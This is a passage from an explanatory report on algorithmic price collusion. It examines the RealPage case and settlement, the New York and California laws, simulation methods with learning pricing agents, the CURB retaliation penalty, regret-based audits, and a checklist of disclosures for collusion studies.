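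Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*, accept that modelling has demonstrated the risk but find very little empirical research on how pricing algorithms behave.

### What RealPage and the state laws rest on

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024, and the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out several allegations, none of which depends on a simulation. Landlords allegedly agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, and to use software that they knew aligned their pricing. The software also allegedly had "guardrails" that overrode its ordinary calculations and tended to push rents up.

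The government's case is about a common supplier, shared data and deliberate design, so it is poor evidence that independent programs learn to collude. Researchers sometimes describe it differently. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, for example, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) present it as a case of pricing systems learning cartel-like behaviour from profit signals.

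The proposed settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and didn't come from active leases. Any limits on rent changes would have to be the same for increases and decreases. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would also forbid the landlord Willow Bridge to agree with other owners, even tacitly, to use a particular product.

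Renters sued separately, and a federal court has approved their settlements, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Settlements like these don't establish how much the software raised rents.

New York and California passed laws in 2025 that also concern tools competitors share. California's law covers all industries. It forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. New York's law applies to housing, and Multifamily Dive describes it as the first state ban on using pricing algorithms to set residential rents. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that it also forbids third parties to operate or license an algorithm that performs a "coordinating function" for landlords.

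RealPage challenged the New York law, and in September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision on landlords' use of such software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the court treated rent recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction reasonably fits the state's goals. The judge called the decision a "close call", and New York has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360. Evidence of how shared software affects rents could matter in judging whether the restriction fits those goals, but simulations of independent learners would add little.

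These laws roughly match Dorner's 2021 recommendations. Dorner thought it was too early to change the law for self-learning programs, but saw a possible case for legislation on centralised pricing software.

One objection to the RealPage settlement is that it is too narrow. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, argues that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The simulations give this objection some support, because Q-learners in the standard logit market reach high prices using only their own profits and public prices. A ban on sharing confidential data would change nothing in that market.

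### Comparing rules before adopting one

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns recorded under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Simulations with learning agents avoid part of this problem, because a researcher can retrain the agents under the new rule.

Suppose the village council tries to lower bread prices by forbidding a bakery to cut its price the day after its rival does. Both bakeries have been charging €4, and each would switch to €3 if either had charged €3 the day before. A researcher who keeps these pricing policies frozen will predict that the ban will have no effect, because neither bakery ever cuts first.

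If the bakeries retrain, one can learn to charge €3 for a single day, earn €180 instead of €150, and return to €4 the next day, while its rival still can't respond. The day after that, the rival sees that both charged €4 the day before, so it charges €4 too. Because the cut goes unpunished, charging €4 every day is no longer an equilibrium, and the ban seems to work.

But that result depends on the bakeries remembering only one day. A bakery with a longer memory can wait for the ban to expire and then charge €3 permanently. At δ = 0.9, a bakery that cuts its price then earns at most €180 on each of two days and €100 a day afterwards. That is worth €1,152, compared with €1,500 for holding the price. The ban would have to last at least nine days for cutting to be worthwhile.

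Retraining the agents addresses the Lucas critique only for responses that the simulation allows. Simulated firms can't punish a rival after a delay if their memory no longer includes the offence. They also can't merge, switch to a shared supplier or replace price cuts with loyalty discounts unless the researcher has included those options.

Sivachandran and Paleja's comparison of two platform rules shows another difficulty. Under one rule, the platform decides which seller to show customers from current prices, and under the other it also considers past prices. The profit index fell from 0.88 without a rule to 0.07 and 0.04, but the researchers trained the sellers under each rule and then measured the index in a market without it. The results show which habits the sellers keep, but a platform choosing a rule needs to know what customers would pay while it is in force. The low profit index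 also does not show that, under the rule based on current prices, one seller charged an average of 1.72, well above the Nash price of 1.47, while the other charged 1.45.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests a rule while it is in force. A simulated regulator charges language-model firms a penalty based on expected damages. The penalty took the largest share of profits while prices stayed above the Nash level, and shrank as prices fell. A real authority would have to estimate the competitive price before it could calculate such damages.

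A regulator should retrain the simulated firms under every candidate rule with the same random seeds, then repeat the comparison while varying when firms update prices and what information they have. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when firms don't all update their prices at once, collusion depends strongly on what information their algorithms use. A restriction on data could therefore appear to have no effect on collusion in a simulation with simultaneous pricing but still reduce it in a real market.

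### Testing a company's plan

Suppose a company and its only rival both charge 1.80 in the standard logit market, and each earns 0.327 per period. The company is considering a permanent cut to 1.60. The result depends on the rival:

| Rival's response | Company's profit per period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps charging 1.80** | 0.363 | +11% |
| **Matches the cut** | 0.272 | −17% |
| **Charges its most profitable reply, 1.53** | 0.236 | −28% |

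If δ is 0.95 and the rival eventually matches the cut, the cut is profitable only when the rival takes at least 18 periods to match it. The company can probably estimate that delay better from its records of earlier price cuts than from a simulation. Learning rivals are more useful for finding responses that the company's managers hadn't considered. The company should train them with many seeds and several algorithms, since a plan that succeeds against one trained rival may just exploit a weak spot in that rival's policy.

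The value of a cost-saving investment can depend less on what the rival does. Lowering the unit cost by 0.1 saves the company 0.041 per period if both firms keep charging 1.80. If a price war pushes both prices down to the old Nash price, the saving is 0.047, because the company sells more. Uncertainty about a price war is therefore a weak reason to delay this investment, though the company still has to check whether its lower cost would provoke the rival to react.

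A company can try a price cut in one region and reverse it, but it can't easily reverse the construction of a factory, so a mistake about the factory is more serious. The company should also ask how a supplier built the simulated rivals. If the supplier trained them on competitors' confidential records, using the simulation to set prices could expose the company to the kind of claim the government brought against RealPage.

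### Remedies for retaliation and for poor learning

The remedy that works depends partly on why simulated prices stay high, which is still unsettled. If they stay high because rivals retaliate against undercutting, a regulator could try to separate programs that have trained together, or forbid them to retaliate. If the firms have not learned that undercutting is profitable, better learning should lower prices.

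Separating the programs may bring only temporary relief, since Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners soon learned to collude with new partners.

Sivachandran and Paleja propose penalising retaliation during training. Their method, CURB, changes each firm's reward to

profit − λ × difference in its pricing after low and high rival prices

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The difference is 0 if the firm prices the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. CURB also gives each firm invented experiences in which it cuts its price and its rival doesn't respond.

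With λ at 0.2, the profit index for two Q-learners fell from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. With three firms, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero.

The accompanying proof covers only two firms and shows that punishment disappears, but not that prices fall. Two firms that always charge the monopoly price would incur no penalty. The proof also requires λ to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit in one period. That gap is about 0.3 in this market, so the proof doesn't cover the successful experiments, which used λ = 0.2.

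Those experiments don't show that punishment caused the high prices either, because invented experiences of successful price cuts could also help firms that had never learned that undercutting pays.

A more serious objection is that CURB would also penalise a shop that lowers its price only to protect its current profit after a rival's cut. Dorner quotes Stephen Breyer, who wrote in a 1988 court decision that judges can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Enforcing CURB would require inspecting firms' training code, and few firms would adopt CURB voluntarily if it prevented them from responding to a rival's price cut.

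#### Testing for regret

Other researchers propose restricting which learning algorithms firms may use, or testing the prices those algorithms produce. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an approach by Hartline and colleagues that uses regret, the extra profit a firm could have earned by choosing differently. An auditor measures swap regret by taking all the periods in which a firm charged a given price and checking whether a different price would have earned more, with rivals' prices unchanged.

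A bakery that charges €4 fails this test, because €3 would have earned more on each of those days whatever its rival charged. The bakery fails whether it feared retaliation or had never learned to undercut, so the regulator doesn't have to settle that dispute first.

The test needs a good estimate of what the firm would have sold at other prices, and it may flag an honest firm that is still learning. Even if one firm passes a related, weaker test, prices may not be competitive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite work in which a rival using a simple fixed strategy raises prices above the Nash level against a learner that passes the weaker test.

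### Should the law restrict information exchange?

Hartline, Wang and Zhang also argue against banning all implicit exchange of information between algorithms. They call information valuable if a firm can use it to earn more than it would have from any single fixed choice. They prove that, in some games, a learner without swap regret can't avoid generating valuable information when its opponent adjusts gradually.

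A simplified version of the proof has 100 rounds and three possible actions. Their payoffs are 0.5, −1 and 0 in each of the first 50 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in each of the last 50. No single action earns more than 0 overall. A learner with no swap regret at any point has to choose the first action throughout the first half, which earns 25. In the second half, it can choose that action at most 25 times before it can tell from its own past payoffs that it would have done better never to use it. It has to switch to the second action for the remaining rounds, so its total is at least 25.

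If a rival's behaviour changes a learner's payoffs, the learner gains useful information about the rival without receiving a message, so a ban on all such information would also prevent useful learning. Hartline and colleagues prefer statistical tests of firms' prices, legal protection for algorithms that pass them, and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and data.

This is a good argument against a complete ban, but the RealPage settlement doesn't impose one. Hartline and colleagues list the Justice Department's remedy as a complete ban on algorithms, although it lets RealPage keep selling software that uses public data and each landlord's own records. The theorem also doesn't show that valuable information is unavoidable in ordinary price competition. Hartline and colleagues cite other work in which learning reaches a Nash equilibrium in some pricing games, and by their definition a Nash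 equilibrium generates no valuable information.

### What a study must disclose

Before anyone relies on a simulation, its authors should disclose at least the following:

| Disclosure | Failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| **Both benchmark prices, with results on the price and profit indices** | Prices above the monopoly level look competitive because profits are low |
| **The allowed prices and the score of random pricing** | The price list produces a high index before the firms learn anything |
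| **Every seed's result and the rules for stopping or discarding runs** | A few selected runs produce the headline |
| **Training time in days or years at a realistic repricing speed** | The firms would take centuries to learn the strategy |
| **The best plan against each frozen rival** | Apparent punishment doesn't deter a longer plan |
| **Full instructions and model versions for language-model firms** | The prompt suggests the strategy or rewards beating rivals instead of earning profit |
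| **Whether firms retrained under each new rule, and what they could see and do** | The rule works only because the firms can't adapt or evade it |
| **The smallest change in assumptions that reverses the recommendation** | The decision depends on a setting that nobody has checked in the real market |
| **Which real data the researchers used, and when they fixed the model** | A fit to known figures passes for a forecast |
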